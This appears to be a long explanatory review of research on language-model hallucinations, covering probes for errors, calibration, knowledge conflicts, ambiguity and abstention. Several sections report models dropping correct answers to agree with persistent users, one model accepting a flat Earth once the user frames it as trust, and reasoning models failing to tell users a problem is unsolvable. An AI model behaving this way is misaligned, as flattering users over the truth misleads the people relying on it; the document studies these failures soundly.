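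To separate the two kinds of hallucination, the researchers turned facts from the Wikidata database into 12,293 unfinished sentences and recorded the most probable answers of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They then blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They labelled a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its probability changed more than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

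They trained separate probes to distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC scores of these probes and of two simpler signals. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's vectors | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
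| Probe on the last token's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

All five methods detected unassociated hallucinations well. On associated ones, the probes did only somewhat better than chance, and the answer's probability was useless. The page views, which involve no measurement of the model, came within about six points of Llama's best probe on unassociated hallucinations, so much of what the probes detect may be how well known the subject is.

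The labelling is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues selected associated hallucinations for their reliance on attention to the subject, so we would expect these to resemble correct answers in that respect. Other comparisons depend less directly on attention. Disturbing the vectors of the subject or the last token affected correct answers and associated hallucinations similarly. At layer 25 of Llama, the last-token vectors for different questions had an average similarity of about 0.2 in both groups, but about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. The model seems to perform much the same computation when it recalls a fact as when it follows a false association.

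The threshold was also strict, because an error counted as associated only if it relied on the subject more than the average correct answer did. The unassociated group may therefore include errors that relied on the subject as much as many correct answers did. The experiment didn't test whether the model had stored Obama's real birthplace, so an associated hallucination may be a failure of recall, as in knowledge overshadowing, or the model may have stored only his association with Chicago.

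### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested what models had stored. They put each trivia question six times to each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, once taking the most probable tokens and five times sampling. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right every time and as ignorant if it was never right, and they left out the cases in between.

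They then asked the known questions again in four altered settings. The mildest only added an instruction to be factual and precise. The second rewrote the request in the voice of an invented person, the third cast the model as a weak student called Bob in a text with typing errors, and the fourth put three other questions with wrong answers before the one being asked. The models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times. The three wrong examples caused the most errors, but even the instruction to be factual produced errors on 4% to 12% of the questions. With that instruction, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

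Simhi and colleagues trained a probe to sort answers into correct, wrong from ignorance, and wrong despite knowledge. With equal numbers of each, guessing would be right 33% of the time. The probe reached 60% to 70% in the setting with wrong examples and about 50% in the others. Even the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the probe could recognise errors on known facts, because a probe that identified ignorance perfectly and chose at random between the other two classes would score 67%. Separate probes for correct answers and errors despite knowledge did perform above chance, so there was some signal, but the three-way result gives little indication of its strength.

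Such a probe has to be trained on the model's own errors. Among questions that two models both knew, the models' errors in the altered settings overlapped by only 10% to 36%. Probes trained on ready-made pairs of right and wrong answers did worse than probes trained on the model's own answers. A probe trained on the model's own errors could also predict some mistakes from the question alone, before the model answered.

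Reminding models to answer factually despite any flaws in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, but at most about 3% of the errors they made from ignorance. Part of this difference comes from how the errors were selected, because a model that normally gets a question right will often return to the right answer after any change in the prompt. Still, we would expect a near-zero effect on errors from ignorance if the model had no stored answer to retrieve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the same model can answer an equivalent question correctly, and a "confabulation" if no change to the prompt or sampling helps.

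### Confident errors and calibration

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that many errors on known facts do not come with low confidence, so the model's probabilities do not reveal them. They again took facts that a model answered correctly every time, then asked for them in the student setting or after a child's request for help with a school project. They measured confidence by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy.

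For each measure, the paper used the threshold that best separated right answers from errors. In the results it highlights, between 10% and 40% of the errors lay on the confident side. For Mistral on one set of trivia questions, the confident errors in the two settings overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for equally large random selections of errors, which suggests they were not just random. Some of this overlap could arise because certain questions draw a confident answer whether it is right or wrong. Greater size did not help in Gemma 2, where the version with 27 billion parameters was about as confident in its errors as the version with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

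Post-training made the model more confident in its errors. In the pretrained Mistral model, about 20% of the errors in the child setting had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the assistant version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A developer who used the pretrained model's threshold of 0.5 for the assistant version would miss many more errors.

This comparison doesn't directly test calibration, because it leaves out how often confident answers are right. A model that gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and gets 50 wrong is well calibrated, even though it was confident in all 50 errors. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives more direct evidence. On a multiple-choice exam, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but matched it less well after post-training. Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect good calibration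 from pretraining, while later training has other objectives.

Even good calibration would not show whether a particular answer is right. It means that about 70 of 100 answers given with 70% confidence are right, but it does not guarantee that anything distinguishes them from the 30 or so that are wrong.

### Whether the signal reaches the answer

An internal signal of uncertainty helps the user only if it affects the answer. *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) argues that models hallucinate mainly because the uncertainty they reliably detect barely affects what they write.

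One study compared 500 factual questions, which the models mostly answered correctly, with 2,000 impossible questions, some of which had false premises. It also included a set of hard questions that the models answered with 20% to 30% accuracy. The study defined an "uncertainty direction" at each layer as the difference between the average vectors for answerable and uncertain questions. In Qwen 2.5, the hard questions lay between the factual and impossible ones along this direction, but much closer to the impossible ones. In the late layers, however, shifting the vectors slightly along this direction hardly changed the next token's probabilities.

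In the main experiment of one study, researchers trained a probe to recognise uncertain questions in two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They then raised the output score of a word such as "unsure" in proportion to the probe's estimate of the probability that the question was uncertain. Refusals on the uncertain questions rose from 0% to 100% in Llama and to 99.75% in Qwen.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Neither pretrained model had been taught to decline questions, so a refusal rate of 0% is unsurprising. Adding enough to a word's score will make a model produce that word whatever it has computed, and the main results don't include a refusal rate for questions the models could answer. The groups of questions also came from different sources, so the probe may have learned to recognise the style of impossible questions.

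Some of Ruscio and Thompson's other measurements fit their argument poorly. In a control test, the output was about as sensitive to small changes along a random direction as along the uncertainty direction (10.63 against 10.78 in Llama's middle layers), so uncertainty was not especially muted. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average confidence of the output was about half as high on hard questions (0.024) as on factual ones (0.047), so the uncertainty did reach the output. They also report that the vectors for uncertain inputs spread over two to three times as many dimensions as those for factual ones, but that ratio comes from an image generator. Their table for three language models shows a ratio of only 1.3 to 1.6. The work is a preprint, and its causal tests cover only those two small models.

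Their account is more plausible for pretrained models than for assistants. In the Gemma chat model, for instance, recognition of a name did influence refusal. The link between recognition and refusal in assistants may still be weak. A forum post, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question is answerable separately from its tendency to abstain.

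### Which errors a warning signal can catch

The signals detect unfamiliarity much better than falsehood. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations. It declined only 28% of those that had produced associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. Training it on associated hallucinations instead raised the 28% only to 33%.

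If we roughly assume that these rates are the same for all subjects, we can apply them to Llama's results on subjects of different popularity. For every 100 questions about the most popular subjects, Llama originally gave 52 right answers, 14 associated hallucinations and 34 unassociated ones. After the training, it would give about 37 right answers and 16 wrong ones. About 10 of the 16 would be associated hallucinations, which made up less than a third of its errors before the training. For the least popular subjects, it would decline about 79 questions in 100, and about 18 of its 21 answers would be wrong, because it had so few right answers to begin with.

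A system that relies on such signals would therefore remove many invented details about little-known people and places but leave most false statements about famous ones. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) similarly argues that errors from wrong stored knowledge usually show low uncertainty. To catch the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago, a system would have to check the answer against something outside the model.

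## When does the prompt lead a model away from what it knows?

Text from outside the model can correct a false answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. A knowledge conflict occurs when the text in front of a model contradicts its parametric knowledge. The model can't tell from the conflict alone which of the two is right. Suppose a hospital gives a model its new guideline, which halves the dose of a drug found in older textbooks. The model should follow the guideline, however thoroughly it learned the old dose. But if a web page misprints the dose, a model that follows the page will give a wrong answer it would otherwise have avoided.

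### False text against a stored answer

To study such conflicts, an experimenter first has to find out what the model would answer without the text. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used four steps:

1. They asked a question without giving any documents, and had the model write a short passage in support of its answer. They discarded questions that the model said it could not answer.
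2. They replaced the answer with another of the same kind, and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting the replacement.
3. A separate language model checked that each passage really supported its answer.
4. They showed the model its own passage and asked again. If the answer changed, they discarded the question because the original answer was not firm.

On PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works, step 4 removed 4% of the questions for GPT-4 and 17% for Vicuna-33B. The researchers then gave eight models from 2023 different mixtures of passages, told them to answer from the text, and let them choose between the stored answer, the replacement and "uncertain". The memory ratio is *m* / (*m* + *c*), where *m* is the number of answers that matched the stored answer and *c* is the number that matched the replacement. The table gives this ratio on PopQA for three of the models.

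| Passages shown | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against the stored answer | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Two for, one against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

When every passage contradicted them, these models dropped their own answers more than nine times in ten. Xie and colleagues also report a strong "confirmation bias" when the passages disagree with each other. On PopQA, however, this bias was mostly weak. With one passage on each side, the eight models averaged 54%, where 50% means no preference. The bias was clearer on a set of true-or-false reasoning questions, where the average was 65%.

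Some influences on the models' answers had nothing to do with the truth. Llama 2 kept its stored answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 83% when it came second. When the researchers only swapped names, so that a sentence described London as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, the models often still answered Washington. They switched to the passage's answer far more often when the passage was fluent and written from scratch.

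A model with a low memory ratio usually chose the passage's answer over its stored one, which can be a correction as well as a mistake, so the ratio is not an error rate. The models had instructions to use the text, and many of their stored answers were false. GPT-4 got 49% of the PopQA questions wrong from memory. In one example, a passage gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and a model that accepts it gives up the right answer, Paris. In another, the passage correctly names Otto Preminger as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and accepting it corrects the model's stored answer, Martin Ransohoff.

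### A user who disagrees

A user can also supply false text over several messages. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, took 1,500 simple questions that GPT-4 could answer and tested each of five models only on those it first answered correctly. One question asks who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The first message merely asserts that it was Noah instead of Jonah. Up to three more messages repeat the claim or argue for it with invented logic, invented credentials or an appeal to emotion.

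After each message, the researchers asked the question again in multiple-choice form and left that question and its answer out of the conversation history. A single bare assertion changed between 4% and 63% of the right answers, depending on the model and test. After four messages, GPT-4 had changed an average of 21% of its right answers, ChatGPT 50% and Llama 2 78%. Invented logical arguments were usually the most effective.

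Some of these changes may be random. GPT-4 had answered all the questions correctly when the researchers selected them, but it got only 95.4% right in the first check, before anyone had tried to persuade it. So the lowest figure after one message, 4%, is about the size of this random variation, but a loss of 21% is much harder to explain as random variation.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) repeated the design with six models from 2024. On general yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o-mini changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 16% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 55% and Llama 3.2 3B in 96%. On medical research questions, the figures were 57%, 87% and 98.5%. Asking the models to state their confidence made them change their answers sooner.

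Huang and colleagues also conclude that size does not guarantee robustness, because the small Qwen 2.5 model resisted better on average than one ten times its size. Much of that difference comes from a third set of questions, about whether a message is hateful, where changing an answer is not clearly an error. The larger model did slightly better on the general questions.

These models are now old, but a prompt can still lead newer ones away from what they know. In a conversation printed in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2, a model trained to think before answering, at first resists the claim that the Earth is flat, but accepts it once the user frames the matter as one of trust between them. This is a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

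A user's disagreement can lead a model away from what it knows, even if the user gives no argument. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 58% of cases across the models tested. Sycophancy here means any shift towards the user's position, including when a model drops a wrong answer, so the 58% does not measure how often models gave up right answers. The problem does not seem to be fading, since agreement with the user was one of the weaknesses that had grown worse in the Stanford test of newer models.

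The pressure can also come from earlier conversations. Some assistants keep notes about their users between sessions, and *Recalling Too Well* (2026) builds tests in which a user has a plausible scientific misconception that favours a particular wrong answer. An assistant that remembers the misconception could adjust its answer to suit the user, who might never learn that it did so.

### Changing an answer without losing the fact

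A model that changes its answer under pressure still stores everything it did before. The conversation changes the text from which the model computes its next answer but leaves its parameters as they were, so the same model will normally give its original answer in a new conversation.

A model may agree with the user but give a different answer when asked afresh in the same conversation. Xu and colleagues used the separate check because models often agreed with a false claim out of sycophancy, and counting their replies would have mixed this agreement with actual changes in their answers. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may also do the reverse, rejecting the user's argument in words and then picking the user's answer in the check.

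Even the separate check only measures what the model answers with the persuasive messages still in its context. A tester could also ask about things that depend on the fact. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* notes that navigation, time zones and astronomy all depend on the shape of the Earth. If a model that has just called the Earth flat still explains correctly why it is night in Tokyo when it is day in London, it has changed little beyond that one statement. If it changes the explanation too, the user's claim has spread to its other answers, which does more harm in a long conversation.

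### Details that have no bearing on the question

True but irrelevant text in a prompt can lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems, in many versions. In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap at $8.00 each, and a bar lasts her two months. She needs 12 / 2 = 6 bars for a year, which cost 6 × $8 = $48. The researchers added that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months.

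Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved the original problem but failed on the new version in three different ways:

- When it reasoned step by step, it charged Maria for a bar every month: 12 × $8 = $96.
- When it first split the problem into smaller questions, it gave Maria the neighbour's 10 months, worked out $8 × 10 = $80, and multiplied that by 12 to get $960.
- When it wrote a short program, it multiplied by two where it should have divided: 2 × 12 × $8 = $192.

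Only the second answer uses the number from the useless sentence, so the sentence can disrupt the calculation without entering it.

With step-by-step reasoning, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72% of the altered ones. Added sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more (to 63%) than unrelated ones (to 81%). Codex solved every version of only 6% of the problems, but this is a strict test because each problem had about 40 versions in the sample. Codex clearly could solve the altered problems, since at least one of 20 attempts was right for 99.7% of them.

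Irrelevant search results can also lead a model away from what it knows. Xie and colleagues gave models only a retrieved passage that did not concern the subject of the question. ChatGPT then gave its stored answer just 10% of the time, chose "uncertain" 72% of the time and gave an answer unrelated to the question 18% of the time. Its "uncertain" replies are reasonable for a model told to answer from the text. Llama 2's results are more worrying, since it gave an unrelated answer 92% of the time. When there were also passages for and against the stored answer, both models mostly ignored the irrelevant text, though Llama 2 still gave unrelated answers 13% of the time when there were three irrelevant passages.

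Irrelevant text does less harm to Llama 3.1 8B, a later model. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that unrelated sentences, or even random tokens, slightly lowered the right answer's score in the pretrained version but not in the assistant version. A related sentence could help. For the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model's top continuations included "love" and "football", but when a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia came first, the model shifted to "Spanish".

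Evidence on the leading models is more indirect. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models the profiles of two similar scientists and asked which one fitted a description. Most details in the profiles could not settle the question, but GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost no errors in 2,925 questions, and DeepSeek V3.2 made none with thinking enabled. These models seem to handle useless details well when the prompt also contains the deciding fact.

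Distraction may still account for many of the errors that remain. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) attributed 47% of errors to distraction by the context and 41% to missing or unstable knowledge on the school arithmetic set that Shi and colleagues took their problems from. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it attributed 85% of errors to failures of knowledge. These percentages are only a rough guide to what went wrong, because the paper used different tests for different sets and describes its categories as patterns of behaviour, not proven causes.

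### A strong association against the prompt

In the cases so far, the prompt had too much influence on the answer, but it can also have too little. Suppose someone wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They need to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. According to Hu and colleagues, many models recommend walking, because text about short distances so often contains that advice.

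Hu and colleagues describe this as a competition between two associations. In simplified form,

odds of the wrong answer = (how much more common its association is in training) × (how far the prompt favours it)

Suppose that "short distance, so walk" is 20 times as common in the training text as "car wash, so take the car", and that the prompt favours driving by a factor of 5. The odds of the wrong answer are then 20 × 1/5 = 4 to 1. A prompt that favoured driving by a factor of 100 would reverse them. (The numbers are invented. The paper's main theorem assumes that the prompt favours neither side, which makes the common association win almost by definition, and an appendix relaxes this.)

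The researchers tested everyday cases with 500 two-option questions in which the obvious choice breaks a condition in the prompt. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a bay to read a mower's serial plate and try a key in its fuel cap, and the user asks whether to drive the mower there or walk over without it. The error rate was 36% for DeepSeek V3.2 without thinking, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9% for GPT-5.2 and 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the official answers are matters of judgement, such as whether to tap a busy theatre technician on the shoulder or send a message, so not every error means the model ignored a condition.

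The other experiment used the pairs of similar scientists again, but gave the model only the two names and the description. The description fits both scientists except for one deciding fact. Two separate questions tested whether the model knew how that fact applied to each scientist.

| Model | Errors, little or no thinking | Errors, more thinking | Share of the latter with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
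| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% | 80% |

For between a third and four-fifths of the errors in the last column, the model could state each of the two facts separately. Supplying the profiles nearly eliminated the errors, so the models could make the comparison but failed to recall the right facts while making it. Gemini's low error rates should be treated with some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

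The experiment does not show that common associations caused these failures. Hu and colleagues could not inspect the training data, and the results did not fit the simplest version of their explanation, that models just prefer famous names. If that were true, models should have made more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but every model made fewer. With more thinking, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% of the time otherwise. The researchers suggest that the relevant associations link a person to a particular award, post or field, which is plausible but untested.

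### Errors with the answer in a table or graph

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, studied the errors that Llama 2 7B makes when the answer is already in the prompt. They gave it 5,000 questions about films, each with about 20 short entries such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". By their count, the model got roughly one in ten wrong. It got more than 80% of questions about tables wrong.

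Li and colleagues also took two measurements inside the model. One compared the model's attention to the entries linking the question to the answer with its attention to the rest. The other measured how closely the vectors behind the answer resembled those of the supporting entries. Answers with low resemblance were wrong more often, with error rates of 11% and 22% in the two low-resemblance groups and 5% and 10% in the other two. They conclude that the model departs from the text and relies on its memory instead.

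The evidence for that last step is thin. The correlation with whether an answer was right was only 0.15 for resemblance and 0.05 in magnitude for attention, so each alone accounts for about 2% of the variation or less. A classifier that combined the two did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83, but it can predict errors without explaining them. The researchers did not report what the model would have answered without the entries, so a wrong answer might come from the model's memory or from misreading a row.

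The scoring may also exaggerate the errors. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly or shared enough words with it. If the reference is "Norway", the reply "The country with the most medals was Norway" scores 0.29 on the usual overlap measure, just below the required 0.3. Some of the errors on tables may therefore be right answers written as full sentences.

### Which to trust

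A sensible policy would compare how reliable the two sources are. Let *m* be the chance that the stored answer is right and *t* the chance that the text is right, and assume that their errors are independent. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the text is

t(1 − m) / [t(1 − m) + m(1 − t)]

This is above one half whenever *t* is greater than *m*. The values below are invented.

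| Conflict | Memory right (*m*) | Text right (*t*) | Chance that the text is the one that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown web page names a new capital of France | 0.99 | 0.80 | 4% |
| A city's own website names a new mayor | 0.50 | 0.98 | 98% |
| A local history gives another opening year for a museum | 0.60 | 0.65 | 55% |

A model that always followed the text would get the first case wrong, and one that always trusted its memory would get the second wrong. In the third, giving only one year would hide how close the decision is, so the model should give both and say that the sources differ.

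The same reasoning applies to users. A user who says "I don't think that's right" gives weak evidence about the capital of France, but one who attaches the minutes of last week's council meeting gives good evidence about who the mayor is. Reliability doesn't matter when someone asks what a document claims or wants to continue a story in which the Earth is flat. In those cases, the model should follow the text even where it is false.

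Estimating *m* and *t* is difficult. A model's internal signals of uncertainty work badly on false answers that resemble recall, so it may rate a wrong memory too highly. It also has little evidence for judging whether a text is reliable. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the fluent passages were persuasive but no more reliable than the clumsy ones, and one message in the study by Xu and colleagues cites a "Global Institute of Uranology" in support of a flat Earth.

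Most of the persuasion tests also reward a model only for resisting false claims. The user is always wrong, so a model that ignored every objection would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject valid corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) acknowledges this limit in the tests it uses. On those tests, training a model only to resist persuasion generally reduced its acceptance of misinformation more than training it to resist false claims and accept true ones. This result doesn't show that resist-only training is better overall, because the tests don't include users who are right.

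## What do models do when a question has no single known answer?

Most benchmark questions have one known answer. Many of the questions people ask have several answers or none, and a model that picks one anyway can mislead the user even if it says nothing false. There are four common cases:

| Case | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Who played Annie? | Name the actress in each film version, or ask which version the user means |
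| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Point out that leopards have no wings |
| No answer yet | Who will win the World Cup in 2050? | Say that nobody knows, and mention any evidence there is |
| Reasonable disagreement | Should a country build nuclear power stations? | Give the agreed facts and the main positions, with the reasons for each |

A bare "I don't know" is a poor reply to most questions that have no single known answer. A model may well know every actress who played Annie and could list them in one sentence. Other questions need a detail that only the user has. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog on a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, a model can explain that the dose in milligrams is five times the dog's weight in kilograms and ask for the weight. Giving a single figure would be dangerous, because a 30 kg dog needs three times as much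 as a 10 kg one.

### Ambiguous questions

Many tests of ambiguity use AmbigQA, a collection of real Google queries. Annotators marked about 56% of the queries as having more than one reading and wrote an answer for each reading. A tester can ask a model whether a question is ambiguous, or ask the question itself and see how the model responds.

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) took the first approach, with about 12,000 queries from AmbigQA and other sources. ChatGPT, the best of the five models tested, classified only 54% of the test queries correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Some of the labels are debatable. "Tell me about the source of Nile" is labelled ambiguous because a board game has that name, but nearly everyone who asks means the river. "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast" is also labelled ambiguous, but the real problem is a false premise, since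 Chromecast is a Google product.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer.

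Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The evidence for recognition is limited, because most models also called many unambiguous questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones even if it couldn't tell them from the others. The instructions to answer may also have discouraged the models from asking for clarification.

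Newer models also tend to choose a reading without asking. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated user asks an AmbigQA question with one reading in mind. If the model asks about the missing detail or answers a different reading, the user supplies the detail. If the model asks about something irrelevant, the user tells it to use its best judgment. Each question is used once per reading, so 1,142 questions produce 3,649 conversations.

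Only 30.5% of the conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and 31.8% of those with GPT-5.4 contained no wrong assumption and no useless question. A model that always guessed the same reading of a question without asking would do almost equally well, matching the user in 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations, or 31.3%. Guessing should work better in everyday use, because most people who ask an ambiguous question mean its most common reading.

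Reluctance to ask is only part of the problem. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But it also averaged 1.8 questions per conversation that it had already asked or the user had already answered, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns.

One likely reason models seldom ask clarifying questions is how developers collect ratings for post-training. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that raters usually compare single replies. A complete answer that assumes one reading then looks better than a clarifying question, whose benefit appears only in the next turn. They simulated that next turn and ranked replies by whether users with different readings ended up with the right answers. Small models trained on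 these rankings scored 4% to 5% higher than models trained on the usual rankings. This supports their explanation, but the gain is modest, and they could only speculate about how commercial models came to behave this way.

### False premises and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a test with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others ask for an opinion, leave out a necessary detail, are unclear, or concern facts that changed after the models' training. Besides "I don't know", the test counts correcting a premise, asking for a detail or presenting several views as abstention. The abstention rate below is the share of these questions on which a model abstained, averaged over the datasets.

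| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 (Qwen 2.5 with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |

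Model size made almost no difference, but the type of question mattered a great deal. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions about future events and unsolved problems, but they almost never abstained on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. The medical questions were multiple choice, which may have made models more likely to pick an answer.

Reasoning training lowered the abstention rate by 28 points in Qwen and 20 in Llama. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail, and sometimes gave a definite answer even when doubts appeared in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to tell the user when it isn't.

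How much abstention falls probably depends on the training method. s1.1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill learned to reason through fine-tuning on worked examples. In Tülu 3, a series of open models published at each training stage, a final stage of reinforcement learning lowered the abstention rate by only one or two points. The rate for OpenAI's o1 was only three points below GPT-4o's. However, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports that reinforcement learning caused a far larger drop in mathematics experiments where wrong answers and "I don't know" earned the same reward.

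The absolute scores may be too high. The grader, a small Llama model, matched human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions included the dataset's label for whether the tested model should abstain, which could have biased its judgments towards that label.

More recent models do well on at least one of the 20 datasets, SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about a passage that does not always contain the answer. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), a Claude model answered 8.5% of the questions it should have declined and a Gemini model 11.3%, compared with 29% to 51% for open models without extra training. The Gemini model gave 283 more exact answers to the answerable questions than the Claude model did, but it also answered 138 more of the unanswerable ones. However, *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

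A high abstention rate also doesn't show that a model abstains on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, let them abstain, and then removed the correct option. ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time with the correct option present and 74% with it missing. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained with the correct option present. Removing the correct option raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points, and the change was statistically clear for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The increase must be small partly because models that don't know the correct answer can't notice that it's missing.

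When a question may contain a false premise, a model also has to judge whether something it doesn't recognise is false or merely new. Thinking may help. On two of AbstentionBench's false-premise sets, o1 did better than GPT-4o, although its average over all the datasets was lower. But models also reject true premises. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions based on web pages published after a cutoff date, so most of their premises were presumably true. Without retrieved documents, 32% of the models' responses to these questions denied the premise. For instance, a model might deny that an election took place because it happened too recently to be in the training data. With retrieved documents, the share fell to 14%. When a premise is unfamiliar, the model should respond that it can't confirm it.

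### One-sided answers to disputed questions

Training can favour one side of a dispute without anyone intending it. If 60% of the training text on a question supports one side, a model that imitates this text will take that side about 60% of the time when it samples its answers. It may take that side every time if the software always picks the most probable token. Post-training can add to the imbalance if raters give higher scores to answers they agree with. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies that attribute political leanings to pretraining data and reinforcement learning rather than any explicit political aim of the developers.

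Researchers often measure a model's political leanings by giving it a questionnaire with fixed answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) argues that this reveals little about ordinary use, because users rarely restrict a model's answers in this way. The wording of the questions can also create an apparent leaning. Research described in *Political Ideology Shifts* found that models were more reluctant to answer "yes" than "no". Such a model would look left-wing if most questions proposed tax cuts, and right-wing if most proposed tax rises, because it would tend to reject either.

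*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) asks models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, but lets them answer in their own words. It varies the prompts and uses an automatic classifier to identify the position each reply takes. It finds that the models lean only slightly left. Open-ended answers are closer to real use than fixed ones, though few users ask a chatbot survey questions.

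Questions that people have actually asked chatbots make a more realistic test. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) first compared models by their positions on bills and court cases. It then took the first substantive question from each of 1,019 political conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and put those questions to the models under study. Three language models from other companies rated the political leaning of each answer. The differences between models on bills and cases also appeared in their answers to these everyday questions, so the slant a user encounters depends partly on which chatbot they use.

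This design shows differences between models better than it shows how far any of them is from neutral. Using judges from other companies stops a model from rating its own answers, but if all the judges lean the same way, they may rate answers that share their leaning as balanced.

*Measuring Political Preferences* calculates, as one of its measures, how closely a model's language resembles that of Republican and Democratic members of the US Congress, which avoids relying on a judge's opinion. However, similar vocabulary does not always mean similar opinions. If one party's legislators speak more like an encyclopedia, a model trained on encyclopedias will sound more like them even when it is neutral.

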